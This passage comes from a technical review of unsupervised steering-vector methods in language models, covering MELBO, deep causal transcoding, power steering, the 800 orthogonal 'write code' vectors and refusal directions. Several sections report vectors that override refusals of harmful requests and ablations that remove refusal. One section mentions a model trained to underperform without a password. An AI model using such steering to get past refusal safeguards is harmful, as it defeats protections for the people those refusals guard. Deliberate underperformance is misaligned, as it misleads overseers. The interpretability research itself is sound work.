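| Difference of randomly paired activations | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 0.8% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 0.5% |

MELBO directions differ only slightly from random ones on this test, and their interval almost reaches 2. The true effect may be larger, because imperfect vectors in a real model would lower p, as they did in a small artificial network with known features. In that network, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions and between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them.

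The exponent p also affects how many directions a model could single out. When p is exactly 2, a matrix with at most d non-zero eigenvalues describes the whole response, so the model can't single out more than d directions from their mixtures. A higher p removes that limit but doesn't show how many directions there are. Researchers also can't rely on a high p alone to find features, because when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for high-p directions in preliminary experiments, some of those they found didn't otherwise behave like features.

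### Deep causal transcoding

MELBO measures only how far the target layer moves. Deep causal transcoding, a successor from late 2024, also models which way it moves. Let Δ(θ) be the average change at the target layer when a vector θ goes in at the source layer. The method approximates this function with a shallow network of m units:

Δ(θ) ≈ Σᵢ cᵢ σ(vᵢ·θ) uᵢ

If the push has a component along a unit's input direction vᵢ, the unit moves the target layer along its output direction uᵢ, with strength set by cᵢ. The input directions can serve as steering vectors. The function σ(x) is x in the linear version, x² in the quadratic version and eˣ − 1 in the exponential version. *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) used the exponential version as an unsupervised baseline.

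The method fits such a network by matching its derivatives at θ = 0 to those of Δ. Trying random pushes would reveal little, because nearly all of them would be almost perpendicular to every vᵢ. The linear version can match only the first derivative, the Jacobian, and the quadratic version can match only the second. The exponential version matches derivatives of every order.

In the linear version, the standard way to find the directions is to take the singular vectors of the Jacobian. These are always orthogonal, so they can't be the true input directions unless those are orthogonal too. For example, suppose a model responds to v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine similarity of 0.6, and each moves the target layer along its own axis with equal strength. The singular vectors are (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, −0.89). The first triggers both responses equally, and the second triggers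 one while suppressing the other, so neither isolates a single response. Even when the true directions are orthogonal, the singular vectors identify them only if the singular values are all different.

Higher derivatives contain the missing information. Suppose the two responses in this example are exponential, so that a push θ moves the target by e^(v₁·θ) − 1 along one axis and e^(v₂·θ) − 1 along the other:

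| Size of push | Change along v₁ | Change along the first singular vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.122 | 0.132 |
| 5 | 149 | 122 |

The blend of both directions has a larger effect than the true direction when the push is small, as the Jacobian predicts, but a smaller effect when the push is large. For the large push, the direction with the largest effect lies within one degree of v₁ or v₂. Searching for the largest change at a suitable R can therefore find non-orthogonal directions that the singular vectors would mix. The same reasoning helps explain MELBO, whose objective is approximately equivalent to that of the exponential version.

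For the quadratic version, a known algorithm can in theory recover about d^1.5 random directions, but its running time grows roughly as d^6. Another algorithm needs less compute but is guaranteed to work only for far fewer than d directions. The exponential version has no such guarantee.

To fit the exponential version, the method uses orthogonalised gradient iteration. Each round starts by making the input directions orthogonal, so that they don't all converge on the same strong response. The method then computes a gradient for each vᵢ and uᵢ, which is the change that would most increase the movement along uᵢ caused by a push of size R along vᵢ. It replaces the old directions with these gradients, rescaled to length one. The final directions don't have to be orthogonal, because this replacement comes after the orthogonalising step.

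About ten rounds are usually enough. Ten rounds for 512 vectors take 5,120 backward passes through the model, compared with 4,096 for the full Jacobian of a model of width 4,096. For one prompt and a 7-billion-parameter model, the search took about 30 seconds on a single H100 GPU.

R again has to be chosen carefully, because a small value makes the Jacobian dominate and a large one brings in noise from high-order derivatives. The calibration procedure pushes the model in random directions and compares the actual changes at the target layer with those the Jacobian predicts. It then chooses the R at which the total squared gap reaches a fixed level, 0.5 in the published experiments. This worked for several models of around 7 billion parameters, but not for a version of Mistral-7B that its developers had hardened against harmful requests. The calibrated R for that model, 0.21, was too small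 to produce meaningful changes, so the researcher raised it to 0.84 by hand.

In a comparison on Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, the exponential version did best, followed by the quadratic and then the linear. Each version was scored only on the best of its 512 vectors, by how far that vector shifted the start of the model's reply to a harmful request from "Sorry" towards "Sure", so the comparison doesn't show which version finds the most behaviours. A linear version that needs less compute, and uses only 32 random combinations of the target layer's coordinates, did better than the exact linear version but can never return more than 32 useful directions.

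In all these searches, the researcher has to choose m, and 512 vectors can produce fewer than 512 distinct behaviours. In one run, at least 240 of the 512 overrode refusals. A search with a large m can also miss some of what a model can do. Researchers had trained one mathematics model to answer badly unless the prompt contained a password. The best of 512 vectors raised its score without the password from 3% to 23%, while the password raised it to 65%.

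### Power steering

The Jacobian may miss non-orthogonal directions, which could make steering vectors based on it much worse. *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (Ayyub and Strand, 2026) tested this with a method called power steering, which uses the top singular vectors directly.

The name comes from power iteration, a way to find these vectors without computing the whole Jacobian J. It starts with a random vector, then repeatedly multiplies it by JᵀJ and rescales it to length one. Each multiplication stretches the part along a singular vector by the square of its singular value. If the largest singular value is twice the second largest, the part along the first singular vector grows four times as much as the part along the second in each round, and about 1,000 times as much over five rounds. Running this on several vectors at once, while keeping them orthogonal,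 gives the top 12 or so.

Searching one pair of layers takes about as much compute as 15 forward passes, so a researcher can examine every pair in a model instead of guessing which one to use. Examining every pair for one prompt on Qwen3-8B took about half an hour on eight GPUs.

Ayyub and Strand compared power steering with MELBO and a difference of means on Qwen3-14B, using seven of Anthropic's tests for risky traits. Power steering and MELBO both steered more strongly than the difference of means and transferred better from one test to another. Despite its linear approximation, power steering nearly matched MELBO when measured by the model's scores for its first token, and did modestly worse when another language model judged whole replies.

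An earlier comparison, on questions about accepting correction or shutdown, shows how much labelled data can still matter after a search without labels. Each of the two searches produced 12 vectors, and the evaluation questions were used to pick the best one from each set. The comparison also included a single difference-of-means vector. At high strengths, the vectors from both searches often stopped the model from giving a clear answer, but the difference-of-means vector never did.

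Power steering also found a vector for step-by-step arithmetic. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a prompt like MELBO's left the model with about 6% accuracy, and the best vector raised it to 90%. The models differ, so this doesn't show that power steering works better than MELBO, whose vector reached 63%. Wider tests of the best vector (from layer 7 to layer 25) and another (from layer 9 to layer 18) gave these results, rounded to whole percentages:

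| Task | No steering | Layers 7 to 25 | Layers 9 to 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems like the training prompt | 8% | 80% | 83% |
| Sums with three variables | 6% | 85% | 90% |
| Adding two-digit numbers | 0% | 71% | 69% |
| Several operations in a row | 11% | 84% | 90% |
| Hard word problems | 79% | 68% | 54% |
| Easy word problems | 96% | 94% | 94% |

The vectors improve the model's answers to problems in the unusual format of the training prompt but worsen its answers to hard word problems, though a steering strength chosen for the first kind may not suit the second. The model already multiplied numbers correctly 97.5% of the time when the prompt stated them plainly, so the vectors may mostly help it handle the format.

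Results on open-ended prompts were much weaker. When the prompt asked for code or a story, most vectors changed only the formatting or style. A rare exception made Qwen3-8B refuse to write a letter in the voice of a Victorian lighthouse keeper, though not every time. The method worked best when the model was already near the boundary between two behaviours, such as complying and refusing, or had an ability that the prompt didn't bring out.

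If v is a singular vector, so is −v, but the full map tested only one of the two, so half of the candidates also went untested. The sign makes little difference to the size of the effect for small pushes, but for large ones it can determine whether there is any effect. In the exponential example above, a push of size 5 along v₁ changes the target by 149, while the same push along −v₁ changes it by only 1.4. Even with labels, researchers can't assume they have the right sign. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) found that difference-of-means vectors pushed the model away from the intended behaviour at most layers on three of four tasks.

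After about the fifth singular vector, the singular values were nearly equal, so the individual vectors were noisy and could differ if the search were repeated. Some of these vectors also changed behaviour, so stopping at the fifth would miss them.

### Starting from the model's text

All the methods so far look for large changes in activations and leave the researcher to check whether the behaviour has changed. Power steering filtered the vectors first, generating text only for those that substantially changed the next-token probabilities. Some of these vectors still altered only the formatting, or inserted one strange token before an otherwise normal reply.

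*Unsupervised Discovery of Steering Vectors* instead changed the output first and then looked for a vector. It added small sets of trainable weights to every layer of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained them to make the model's predictions differ from the original's. A second term in the objective rewarded confident predictions, because without it the model learned to produce gibberish. The paper then used the average difference between the new and old activations as a steering vector, and had another language model judge whether the vector reproduced the new behaviour.

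Five of the 20 training runs gave interpretable vectors that changed the model's behaviour. Three of them steered it cleanly, one each towards asking follow-up questions, preachiness and empathy. In another run, the retrained model became rude in almost every context, but the vector from that run couldn't reproduce the rudeness. A list of steering vectors can therefore leave out behaviours that a small change to the weights would produce.

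Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, find steering directions without training anything. They sampled 30 answers to the same prompt from a model, averaged the activations over each answer and took the first two principal components of the 30 averages. They then steered the model both ways along each component, and another language model labelled the contrast between the resulting texts with a word such as "formality" or "sarcasm". To test the components, they asked people which style controls they would want for each of 20 prompts. For Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the components matched a requested control, compared with 38.4% for the same analysis applied to the text alone.

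The matching was fairly loose, and the percentage of components that matched fell steadily as the criterion became stricter. The percentage also depended on the model, and was only 35.3% for DeepSeek-7B-Chat, where the leading components mostly reflected the structure of the answers. On repeated runs with new random samples, 82.5% of the style labels reappeared, so the leading components are fairly stable.

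However, that stability applies only to the two components per prompt that Mallavarapu and Gu kept. Even if they had kept more, thirty answers could have given at most 29 components. The method is also likely to miss anything the model rarely does without steering, because it relies on the model's own variation between answers.

### How many vectors were worth keeping

The table covers seven runs for which researchers reported how many vectors produced a notable behaviour. The last column groups vectors with the same broad effect.

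| Run | Vectors | Notable vectors | Distinct behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELBO, harmful request, Qwen-14B-Chat | 32 | 4 | 3 |
| MELBO, arithmetic, Qwen-1.8B | 32 | 7 | 1 |
| MELBO, planted behaviours, Qwen-1.8B base | 100 | 5 | 2 |
| MELBO, planted behaviours, Qwen-1.8B chat | 100 | 3 | 2 |
| MELBO replication, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 128 | at least 6 | 5 |
| Deep causal transcoding, harmful requests, Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 512 | at least 240 | 1 |
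| Training for different output, Qwen1.5-14B | 20 | 5 | 5 |

The shares run from 3% to nearly half, but they don't measure how densely behaviours fill activation space. The transcoding count includes only vectors that overrode refusals, so it leaves out any other behaviours in that run. The counts for the planted-behaviour runs include only vectors that reproduced the planted behaviour. Some others mixed arithmetic with detective stories or botany, and a different observer might have counted those too. Grouping vectors into behaviours also takes judgement. Two vectors made Qwen-14B-Chat comply, but one tended to slip into fantasy and the other into talk of simulations, so the first row could count four behaviours instead of three.

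The prompt limits which vectors a run can find. The search with the arithmetic prompt found a reasoning vector and the search with the harmful request found vectors that affect refusal, so both mostly explored alternatives to the reply the model was about to give. Searching with more prompts would probably find more vectors, but these experiments don't show how quickly the list would stop growing.

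Searching more layers can add vectors without adding behaviours. A complete power-steering map of Qwen3-1.7B-Base covers 378 pairs of layers, which at 12 vectors per pair would give 4,536 vectors. Many of these could be near-copies. In Qwen3-8B, the top vectors for the layer pairs 14→19 and 14→27 had a cosine similarity of 0.96. On a harmful request, the top vectors from layers 5, 7, 11, 13, 14 and 16 all weakened refusal even though they pointed in different directions, so counting directions across layers would count that one behaviour six times.

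## Why hundreds of different vectors can have the same effect

Duplicates also turn up within a single layer. In one small model, a search found more than 800 vectors that make the model write computer code, each at right angles to all the others. Counting orthogonal vectors would therefore give more than 800 directions for what most readers of the output would see as one behaviour. The proposed explanations differ over whether the model has one direction for writing code, hundreds, or no definite number.

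### The code-writing vectors

Goldman-Wetzler and Turner (2024), in *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors*, worked with Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, whose residual stream has 2,048 dimensions. They started from a vector that MELBO, the search for large downstream changes, had found at layer 8. It made the model answer in Python even when the question had nothing to do with programming. They then searched for other vectors with the same effect:

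1. Add the original vector at layer 8 on one prompt and record the activations at layer 16, averaged over tokens.
2. Adjust a new vector by gradient descent so that it produces nearly the same average at layer 16.
3. After each adjustment, remove any part of the new vector that lies along the original or along a vector found earlier.
4. Add the finished vector to the list and start again.

The third step keeps all the vectors orthogonal, apart from rounding error, so there could be at most 2,048 of them. The search produced 1,558 before the new vectors shrank to nothing. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner tested the vectors by using them to steer the model on a harmful request that it normally refuses.

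| Position in the list | Typical reply |
|---|---|
| 1 to about 890 | code, mostly Python |
| About 890 to 1,030 | code, less reliably |
| About 1,030 to 1,300 | refusals and some compliant answers, with little code |
| About 1,300 to 1,558 | mostly refusals |

They also used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the next-token probabilities each vector produced at the last token of that prompt with those the original vector produced. The divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. It stayed near zero for about the first 700 vectors, then swung between low and high values before settling at a high one. They suspect that gradient descent found a coding vector on some attempts in the middle stretch but not on others.

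The new vectors are much longer than the original, whose length MELBO had fixed at 7. The first 700 or so have lengths of around 20. When Goldman-Wetzler and Turner shortened some of the new vectors to 7, the model refused as usual. The count of 800 therefore depends on how long the vectors are allowed to be, and the search set no limit. A search that penalised length might have found shorter vectors, but nobody knows how many.

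Averaging the vectors gave a puzzling result. The average of the first two sometimes produced code and sometimes a refusal, the average of the first three produced a compliant answer without code, and the average of the first 20 produced a refusal. A reader of the post pointed out that averaging also shortens orthogonal vectors. By Pythagoras's theorem, the sum of n orthogonal vectors of length a has length a√n, so their average has length a/√n:

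| Vectors averaged | Length of the average | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | code |
| 2 | 14.1 | code, a refusal or a mixture |
| 3 | 11.5 | compliant, no code |
| 20 | 4.5 | refusal |

The average of nine or more vectors is shorter than 7, and even the individual vectors failed to produce code at that length. The averages produced code again when Goldman-Wetzler restored their length by multiplying each one by √n, where n is the number of vectors averaged.

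The two researchers repeated the search for three other MELBO vectors. One overrode refusals, one made the model reply as an alien species, and one made it set a problem in mathematics, physics or computing. A closer look at the text later revealed about 800 vectors each for the alien and problem-setting behaviours too. Few of these had been apparent at first because few of the new vectors had a divergence near zero, which had suggested that rarer behaviours have fewer vectors. The divergence covers only one token of one prompt, so it can miss vectors that produce the same kind of reply in different words.

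### One direction with a small share in every vector

Perhaps the model has a single coding direction, and each of the 800 vectors works because a small part of it lies along that direction. Let u be the coding direction, with length one, and let e₁, …, eₙ be the new vectors rescaled to length one. Because they are orthogonal, Bessel's inequality limits their total overlap with u:

(u·e₁)² + (u·e₂)² + … + (u·eₙ)² ≤ 1

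If 800 orthogonal vectors are all equally similar to u, each can have a cosine similarity with u of at most 1/√800, or about 0.035. Some could exceed this only if others fell below it. At most 11 orthogonal vectors could each have a cosine similarity of 0.3 with u. If rounding error let the vectors have cosine similarities of up to 0.01 with each other, the limit would rise only to 12, so rounding error can't explain how there could be 800 such vectors.

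A cosine similarity of 0.035 with u is tiny, but the new vectors are long. A vector of length 20 would push the activation 20 × 0.035 = 0.7 along u. The original vector, with length 7, would need a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to push equally far. Shortening one of the new vectors to length 7 would cut its push to about 0.25, which could explain why the shortened vectors failed. The lengths are therefore compatible with a single coding direction.

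Other predictions of this explanation are less convincing. A vector pointing exactly along u would need a length of only 0.71 to produce code, a tenth of the original vector's length. MELBO searches for the vector with the largest effect at a given length, so it would be odd for it to find one with 99% of its squared length in directions that don't contribute to the effect.

Random vectors would also work surprisingly often. In 2,048 dimensions, a random vector of length 20 typically moves the activation about 0.44 along u, in one direction or the other. About one in 18 would move it at least 0.71 in the right direction. But Mack and Turner found random vectors uninteresting at every strength they tried, although they used other models and did no formal count.

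The averages are the clearest evidence against the single-direction explanation. Averaging shortens the vectors by cancelling the parts they don't share, but it leaves their average push along u unchanged. If 20 vectors each push the activation 0.71 along u, their average does too, and its cosine similarity with u rises to 0.16. The average should therefore produce code at least as well as any of the 20, but the model refused. The result for the rescaled average doesn't change this, because the unscaled one should already have worked. A single direction could still contribute if the rest of each vector also mattered, for example by moving the activation out of a region where small pushes have little effect.

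### Spare copies of a feature

Goldman-Wetzler and Turner suggest that the model might have many directions for the same feature. A common feature such as coding has to appear alongside many others, and features whose directions overlap can interfere with each other. With several directions for coding, the model could use whichever interfered least with the other active features.

This predicts more vectors for common behaviours than for rare ones. The divergence measurements seemed to support that, but the later count of about 800 vectors for each of the rarer behaviours removes most of that support. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner had already called the evidence post hoc, and they doubted that a model would need as many as 800 copies.

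Three sets of 800 orthogonal vectors, for coding, alien replies and problem-setting, would need 2,400 dimensions if no vector in one set were a combination of vectors from the others. The model has only 2,048, so the subspaces must overlap. Overlapping directions are normal in superposition, but the overlap means that the 800 coding vectors can't be dimensions used only for code.

Another reader proposed a more specific version of the idea, in which each vector makes the model plan to use a particular token common in code, such as a keyword, and the model then writes a program around it. This would explain why the vectors differ and why an average of them might not correspond to any token. It would be fairly easy to test by checking whether each vector makes a particular token more likely, but no such test has appeared.

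### Vectors outside the model's normal range

The vectors could also be adversarial, exploiting quirks of the network that ordinary text never triggers. Their unusual length suggests this. But they also produced code on prompts that the search didn't use, which one wouldn't expect from vectors fitted to the peculiarities of a single prompt. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner also argued that an adversarial search should find equally many vectors for every behaviour, and at first the numbers found seemed to differ. The counts now look similar, so this argument no longer counts against the adversarial explanation.

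In a strict sense, all steering takes a model outside its normal range. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, with probability one, no prompt produces exactly the same activations as a steered model. The possible prompts are countable, so their activations are countably many points in a continuous space, and adding a vector almost never produces another of those points. The proof covers random and difference-of-means vectors. Even a vector built to match another prompt's activation at one token will almost surely fail to match at the next.

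This applies to every steering vector, so it doesn't show that the 800 are abnormal. It also doesn't measure distance, since a steered activation could be extremely close to a natural one without being equal to it. The important question is whether steering uses the same mechanisms as ordinary coding requests. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) defines a hidden pathway as a unit, direction or circuit that is inactive on natural inputs in a given context but influences behaviour during an intervention. If the 800 vectors work through hidden pathways, they show how many ways there are to force the model to write code, but not what normally causes it to do so.

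Goldman-Wetzler and Turner propose having the model write code many times without steering and checking whether its activations extend unusually far along any of the vectors. If they do along many vectors, that would support the spare-copies explanation, but if they do along only a few, most of the vectors are probably artificial.

### Later layers that merge different inputs

Vectors that are orthogonal at layer 8 don't have to remain orthogonal at layer 16. One reader of the post steered the model with each vector on a harmless question about feeding a cat and compared the resulting activations at layer 16. The coding vectors produced activations with high cosine similarity to each other, while randomly initialised vectors produced much less similar ones. Vectors near the end of the list often failed to produce code, and their activations were also less similar to the first vector's.

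The search was designed to make the effects converge, so these measurements confirm that they do but don't explain why the search could succeed 800 times. The new finding is that the match carried over to a prompt unrelated to code.

The model must merge the vectors at least partly through non-linear steps. A matrix that sends 20 different vectors to the same output also sends their average to that output, but the model refused with the average of 20.

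A made-up rule shows how this could work. Suppose the later layers add up the squares of 800 coordinates, and the model writes code if the total reaches 200. A push of 20 along any one coordinate gives 400, which is enough. The average of two such pushes gives 10² + 10² = 200, which is just enough. The average of three gives 133 and the average of 20 gives 20, which are both too low, but multiplying the average of 20 by √20 brings the total back to 400. A single push of length 7 gives 49, which is also too low. These outcomes match the results for the new vectors, but the original vector works at length 7, so it would need a coordinate with more weight. The rule's Jacobian is zero when all the coordinates are zero, so a count based on small pushes from there would find none of the 800 directions.

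The basins that Finlayson and colleagues described would produce a similar pattern. A push of 20 could move the activation out of the basin for refusals and into one for code, while a push of 4.5 might leave it in the refusal basin. Nobody has mapped the basins around these vectors.

Small pushes also merge a great deal. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed the Jacobian of every layer in three models and multiplied each model's Jacobians together to see how a push travels to the end of the network. They measured effective rank by applying the entropy formula to shares of squared singular values. For Llama 3.1 8B, the effective rank was about 436 for the last layer's Jacobian but 6.7 for the product of all the layers' Jacobians. For OLMo 3 7B, the product's effective rank was about 326 before training and 42 after it, so training produced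 most of the merging. Their calculation treats each token in isolation, so it leaves out the movement of information between tokens.

Vectors can also have similar effects without passing through a shared state in the middle of the network. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) compared vectors trained separately at different layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Excluding the last layer's vector, their effects on the output scores had cosine similarities of at least 0.75. But an early vector's effect on a later layer didn't simply match the vector trained there, and the paper concludes that the layers use different mechanisms. The effects may therefore merge as late as the final choice of words.

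### The 240 vectors from deep causal transcoding

A search that doesn't force its vectors to be orthogonal gives a better idea of how similar they are. In the deep causal transcoding run on Qwen1.5-7B-Chat described earlier, at least 240 of 512 vectors overrode refusals. The average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of these 240 was 0.36, with a standard deviation of 0.19. Random vectors in a space of 4,096 dimensions would average about 0.012.

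The researcher described the 240 vectors as linearly independent and not concentrated in a lower-dimensional subspace, citing a condition number of about 38. The condition number is the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of the matrix the vectors form, and it would be infinite if any vector were a linear combination of the others.

The cosine similarities show much more concentration than this suggests. For n vectors of length one, the participation ratio equals n² divided by the sum of the squared cosine similarities over all n² ordered pairs, including each vector paired with itself. The mean of a squared quantity is its squared mean plus its variance, so two different vectors have an average squared cosine similarity of 0.36² + 0.19² = 0.166. There are 240 × 239 = 57,360 ordered pairs of different vectors, and each of the 240 self-pairs contributes 1:

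240² / (240 + 57,360 × 0.166) ≈ 5.9

The 240 vectors therefore have a participation ratio of about 6, compared with about 227 for 240 random vectors in the same space. The same figures imply that the strongest component holds between 17% and 41% of the vectors' total squared length. The condition number of 38 is compatible with this, since it means that the weakest component has 1/38² = 1/1,444 of the strongest component's squared length, which is small but not zero.

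A participation ratio of 6 shows that the 240 vectors are largely variations on a few shared directions. It doesn't necessarily mean that there are six refusal-overriding directions, because the same value could come from six equally strong components or from one component with 40% of the squared length and hundreds of weak ones sharing the rest.

Any 240 orthogonal vectors of equal length have a participation ratio of exactly 240, regardless of the model. The 800 coding vectors likewise have a ratio of about 800 because the search required them to be orthogonal. Orthogonal sets therefore can't measure how many directions a behaviour has, but they do show that very different vectors can produce it.

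The 240 vectors don't seem to be noisy copies of a single direction either. If they were, averaging them would cancel the noise, and the average, rescaled to the same length, would steer better than any of them. The table uses the "Sure" versus "Sorry" measure from before, as a difference between the model's raw scores for the two words:

| Vector added | Score |
|---|---|
| Individual vectors, average | 7.85 |
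| Individual vectors, best | 14.19 |
| Average of the 240, rescaled | 9.80 |
| Strongest shared component, rescaled | 10.31 |

The average does better than a typical vector, so the shared part matters. But the best individual vector does much better still, which suggests that some of what the average removes is useful. (The score only covers the first word of the reply, and the best of 240 vectors may owe part of its lead to luck.)

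### The proof that behaviour can't identify a vector

Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that behaviour alone can never identify a unique steering vector. They use the fact, given in the first section, that adding to v any vector that the Jacobian J sends to zero leaves the first-order effect unchanged. Here J runs from one layer to the model's scores for all possible next tokens. The vectors that J sends to zero form its null space, which has d minus the rank of J dimensions. If the null space contains at least one direction, the proof is correct, because adding different multiples of a vector in that direction to v gives infinitely many vectors, pointing in different directions, with the same first-order effect.

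The null space of J may contain only the zero vector, because J's rank can be as high as d, its number of columns. J has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and vocabularies are much larger than d. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge this maximum rank in an appendix. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) derives the same limit for Gemma-2-2B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and 2,304 dimensions.

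The measured Jacobians also suggest that models don't erase directions completely. Fernando and Guitchounts report finite condition numbers for the layers of their models, whereas a layer that erased a direction would have an infinite one. In Llama 3.1 8B, typical values were between 100 and 1,000 in the middle layers and reached about a million elsewhere. The end of the network is a near-exception, because the model rescales the final activation by its length and so ignores any push that only makes it longer or shorter. But the push at an earlier layer that changes only the final activation's length differs from prompt to prompt, and Venkatesh and Kurapath's definition of equivalence requires the same outputs on every prompt.

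The paper therefore uses an effective rank, which is the number of singular values above a cutoff, such as 1% of the largest. Directions below the cutoff still have weak effects, so the count depends on the cutoff. *CAST* (2025) found that the effective rank of one GPT-2 layer rose from 64 to 507 as the cutoff fell from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁸.

The published estimates come from the variation of activations over 200 prompts, not from the Jacobian. Venkatesh and Kurapath found effective ranks of 57 to 63 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 116 to 139 for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Two hundred activations can't vary in more than 199 dimensions, so this method would have given a null space of at least 95% for any model of Llama's width. The paper reports a null space of about 94% for Llama and 86% for Qwen, but its own formula gives 98.6% and 93.2% for ranks of 57 and 139. They acknowledge that they didn't check whether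 directions with little variance also have little effect. The experiments on removing principal components showed that they often don't.

Estimates of the Jacobian's effective rank are higher but very uncertain. Sarkar and Deka estimated it at about 1,990 out of 2,304 dimensions for one layer of Gemma-2-2B. They extrapolated from the number of influential latents in increasingly large sparse autoencoders. The 95% interval is 545 to 5,130, so its upper end is more than twice the maximum possible rank. Their participation ratio, computed from the latents' influence scores, was only about 280.

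A weaker version of the argument holds without an exact null space. If a direction's effect is a thousand times smaller than that of v, a researcher can add a fairly large amount of it to v without changing the output much. How far they can turn v this way depends on how much change in the output they accept, and the linear argument holds only while the combined vector stays small.

### Tests that could hardly fail

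Venkatesh and Kurapath's main experiment compared the effect of steering with v to that of steering with v plus a random perpendicular vector of length one. They scored the outputs for five traits, such as formality and politeness, and measured the difference using Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. With ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen, both below the 0.2 threshold under which they treated the effects as equivalent.

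This result would be likely even in a model with no null space. Suppose J is the identity matrix, so every direction has a separate effect, and a trait's score is the component along v. Adding a vector orthogonal to v would leave the score unchanged, although it would change other outputs. The added vector may also be small compared with v. If v has length 10, adding a vector of length 1 turns it by less than six degrees. Repeating the test with 50 random vectors, as the paper also does, has the same problem.

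Even so, the two conditions did not always pass the equivalence test. On prompts similar to those used to extract the vectors, Cohen's d between them was around 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. The paper attributes this to noisy classifiers, but 0.7 is more than three times its equivalence threshold.

An experiment in the appendix is more informative, because it adds an orthogonal vector as long as v and compares the scores for all possible next tokens. The added vector changed these scores by 54% to 105% as much as adding v to the unsteered model did. If it were mostly in the null space, the scores would have barely changed.

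The paper interprets the same experiment as evidence of equivalence, because replacing v with a random vector moved the scores further than adding an orthogonal one. But the replacement both removes v and adds another vector. By Pythagoras's theorem, two orthogonal changes of equal size combine into one √2 times as large. The effect of adding the orthogonal vector, divided by the effect of the replacement, should therefore be about 0.71 when v and a random vector have equally strong effects, and lower when v's is stronger. The five ratios for Qwen were between 0.67 and 0.73. For formality in Llama, v moved the scores by 119 and the orthogonal vector by 64, so the replacement should move them by √(119² + 64²) ≈ 135, and it moved them by 137. These results are what one would expect from ordinary random vectors, and explaining them doesn't require a null space.

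The comparison between extraction methods doesn't show whether the two vectors for a trait have the same effect or both have little effect. The vectors were a difference of means and the first principal component, and no Cohen's d exceeded about 0.25 in absolute value. If steering raised a trait's average score by 0.03 and the standard deviation were 0.2, Cohen's d between steering and not steering would be 0.15, so steering would be equivalent to doing nothing by the paper's threshold.

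The signs of the vectors suggest that many of them had weak effects. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so if these components had strong effects, some should have pushed the trait the wrong way, making their effects very different from those of the other vector in the pair. None of the ten did. The researchers don't seem to have matched the signs by angle, since three of the ten pairs had negative cosine similarities. They might have chosen each sign by its effect, but weak effects are a simpler explanation.

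### Better evidence, and a limit to it

Other experiments show more convincingly that different vectors can have the same effect. As mentioned earlier, Braun and colleagues got similar average effects from vectors with cosine similarities as low as 0.07. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) trained vectors to make a model treat a codename as a particular function, such as dividing by four. Different random seeds gave vectors with low cosine similarity to each other, although nothing in the training forced them apart. The vectors were also very different from the obvious choice, the activation for the real function minus the activation for its codename.

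*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports a similar case in Gemma-3 12B. Vectors from two sets of test questions, and from all the questions combined, pointed in similar directions. A vector from a third set didn't align with them, but it still worked on questions from one of the other sets. This third vector acted at an earlier layer, so its different direction may partly reflect how the model transforms the same information between layers.

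*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* reports five trait vectors in one model that all mainly raised autonomy. The vectors were not forced to be orthogonal, yet the largest cosine similarity between any two was 0.086. They would count as five directions by angle but only one by main effect.

A given method applied to one kind of prompt still seems to produce nearly the same vector each time. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026, not Braun and colleagues' similarly titled paper) computed difference-of-means vectors from samples of various sizes and compared them with a vector from 500 pairs of activations. For most behaviours, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150, though these figures are somewhat raised because the samples came from the same 500 pairs.

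## Refusal: one behaviour counted many ways

Researchers have counted directions for refusal more often than for any other behaviour, and their counts range from one to hundreds. Most of the gap arises because some researchers looked for the fewest directions that control refusal, while others looked for as many as they could find.

### One direction

The count of one comes from Arditi and colleagues, who in 2024 studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed many difference-of-means vectors from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and kept the one that worked best. Ablating its direction greatly reduced refusals of 100 harmful requests, and adding the vector made the models refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

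One direction was therefore enough to control refusal in these models. But the procedure always returns exactly one vector, so it couldn't have found a second. Arditi and colleagues call their result an existence proof and say the direction's meaning is unclear because it might represent harm or danger instead of refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and others found a harmfulness direction at the user's instruction in 2025, and a separate refusal direction at the tokens that follow it. A model could still represent a request as harmful after a manipulated prompt had stopped it from refusing.

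### Cones of refusal directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for more refusal directions in seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They used gradient descent to train each direction so that adding it made refusal steadily more likely as the strength increased, and ablating it stopped refusals without changing replies to harmless requests.

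They then looked for whole regions in which every direction met both conditions. Each region was a cone built from N orthogonal directions b₁, …, b_N, and it contained every direction of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λᵢ below zero

With N = 2, the cone is a quarter of a plane. With N = 5, it covers 1/32 of the directions in its five-dimensional subspace, because all five weights must have the right sign.

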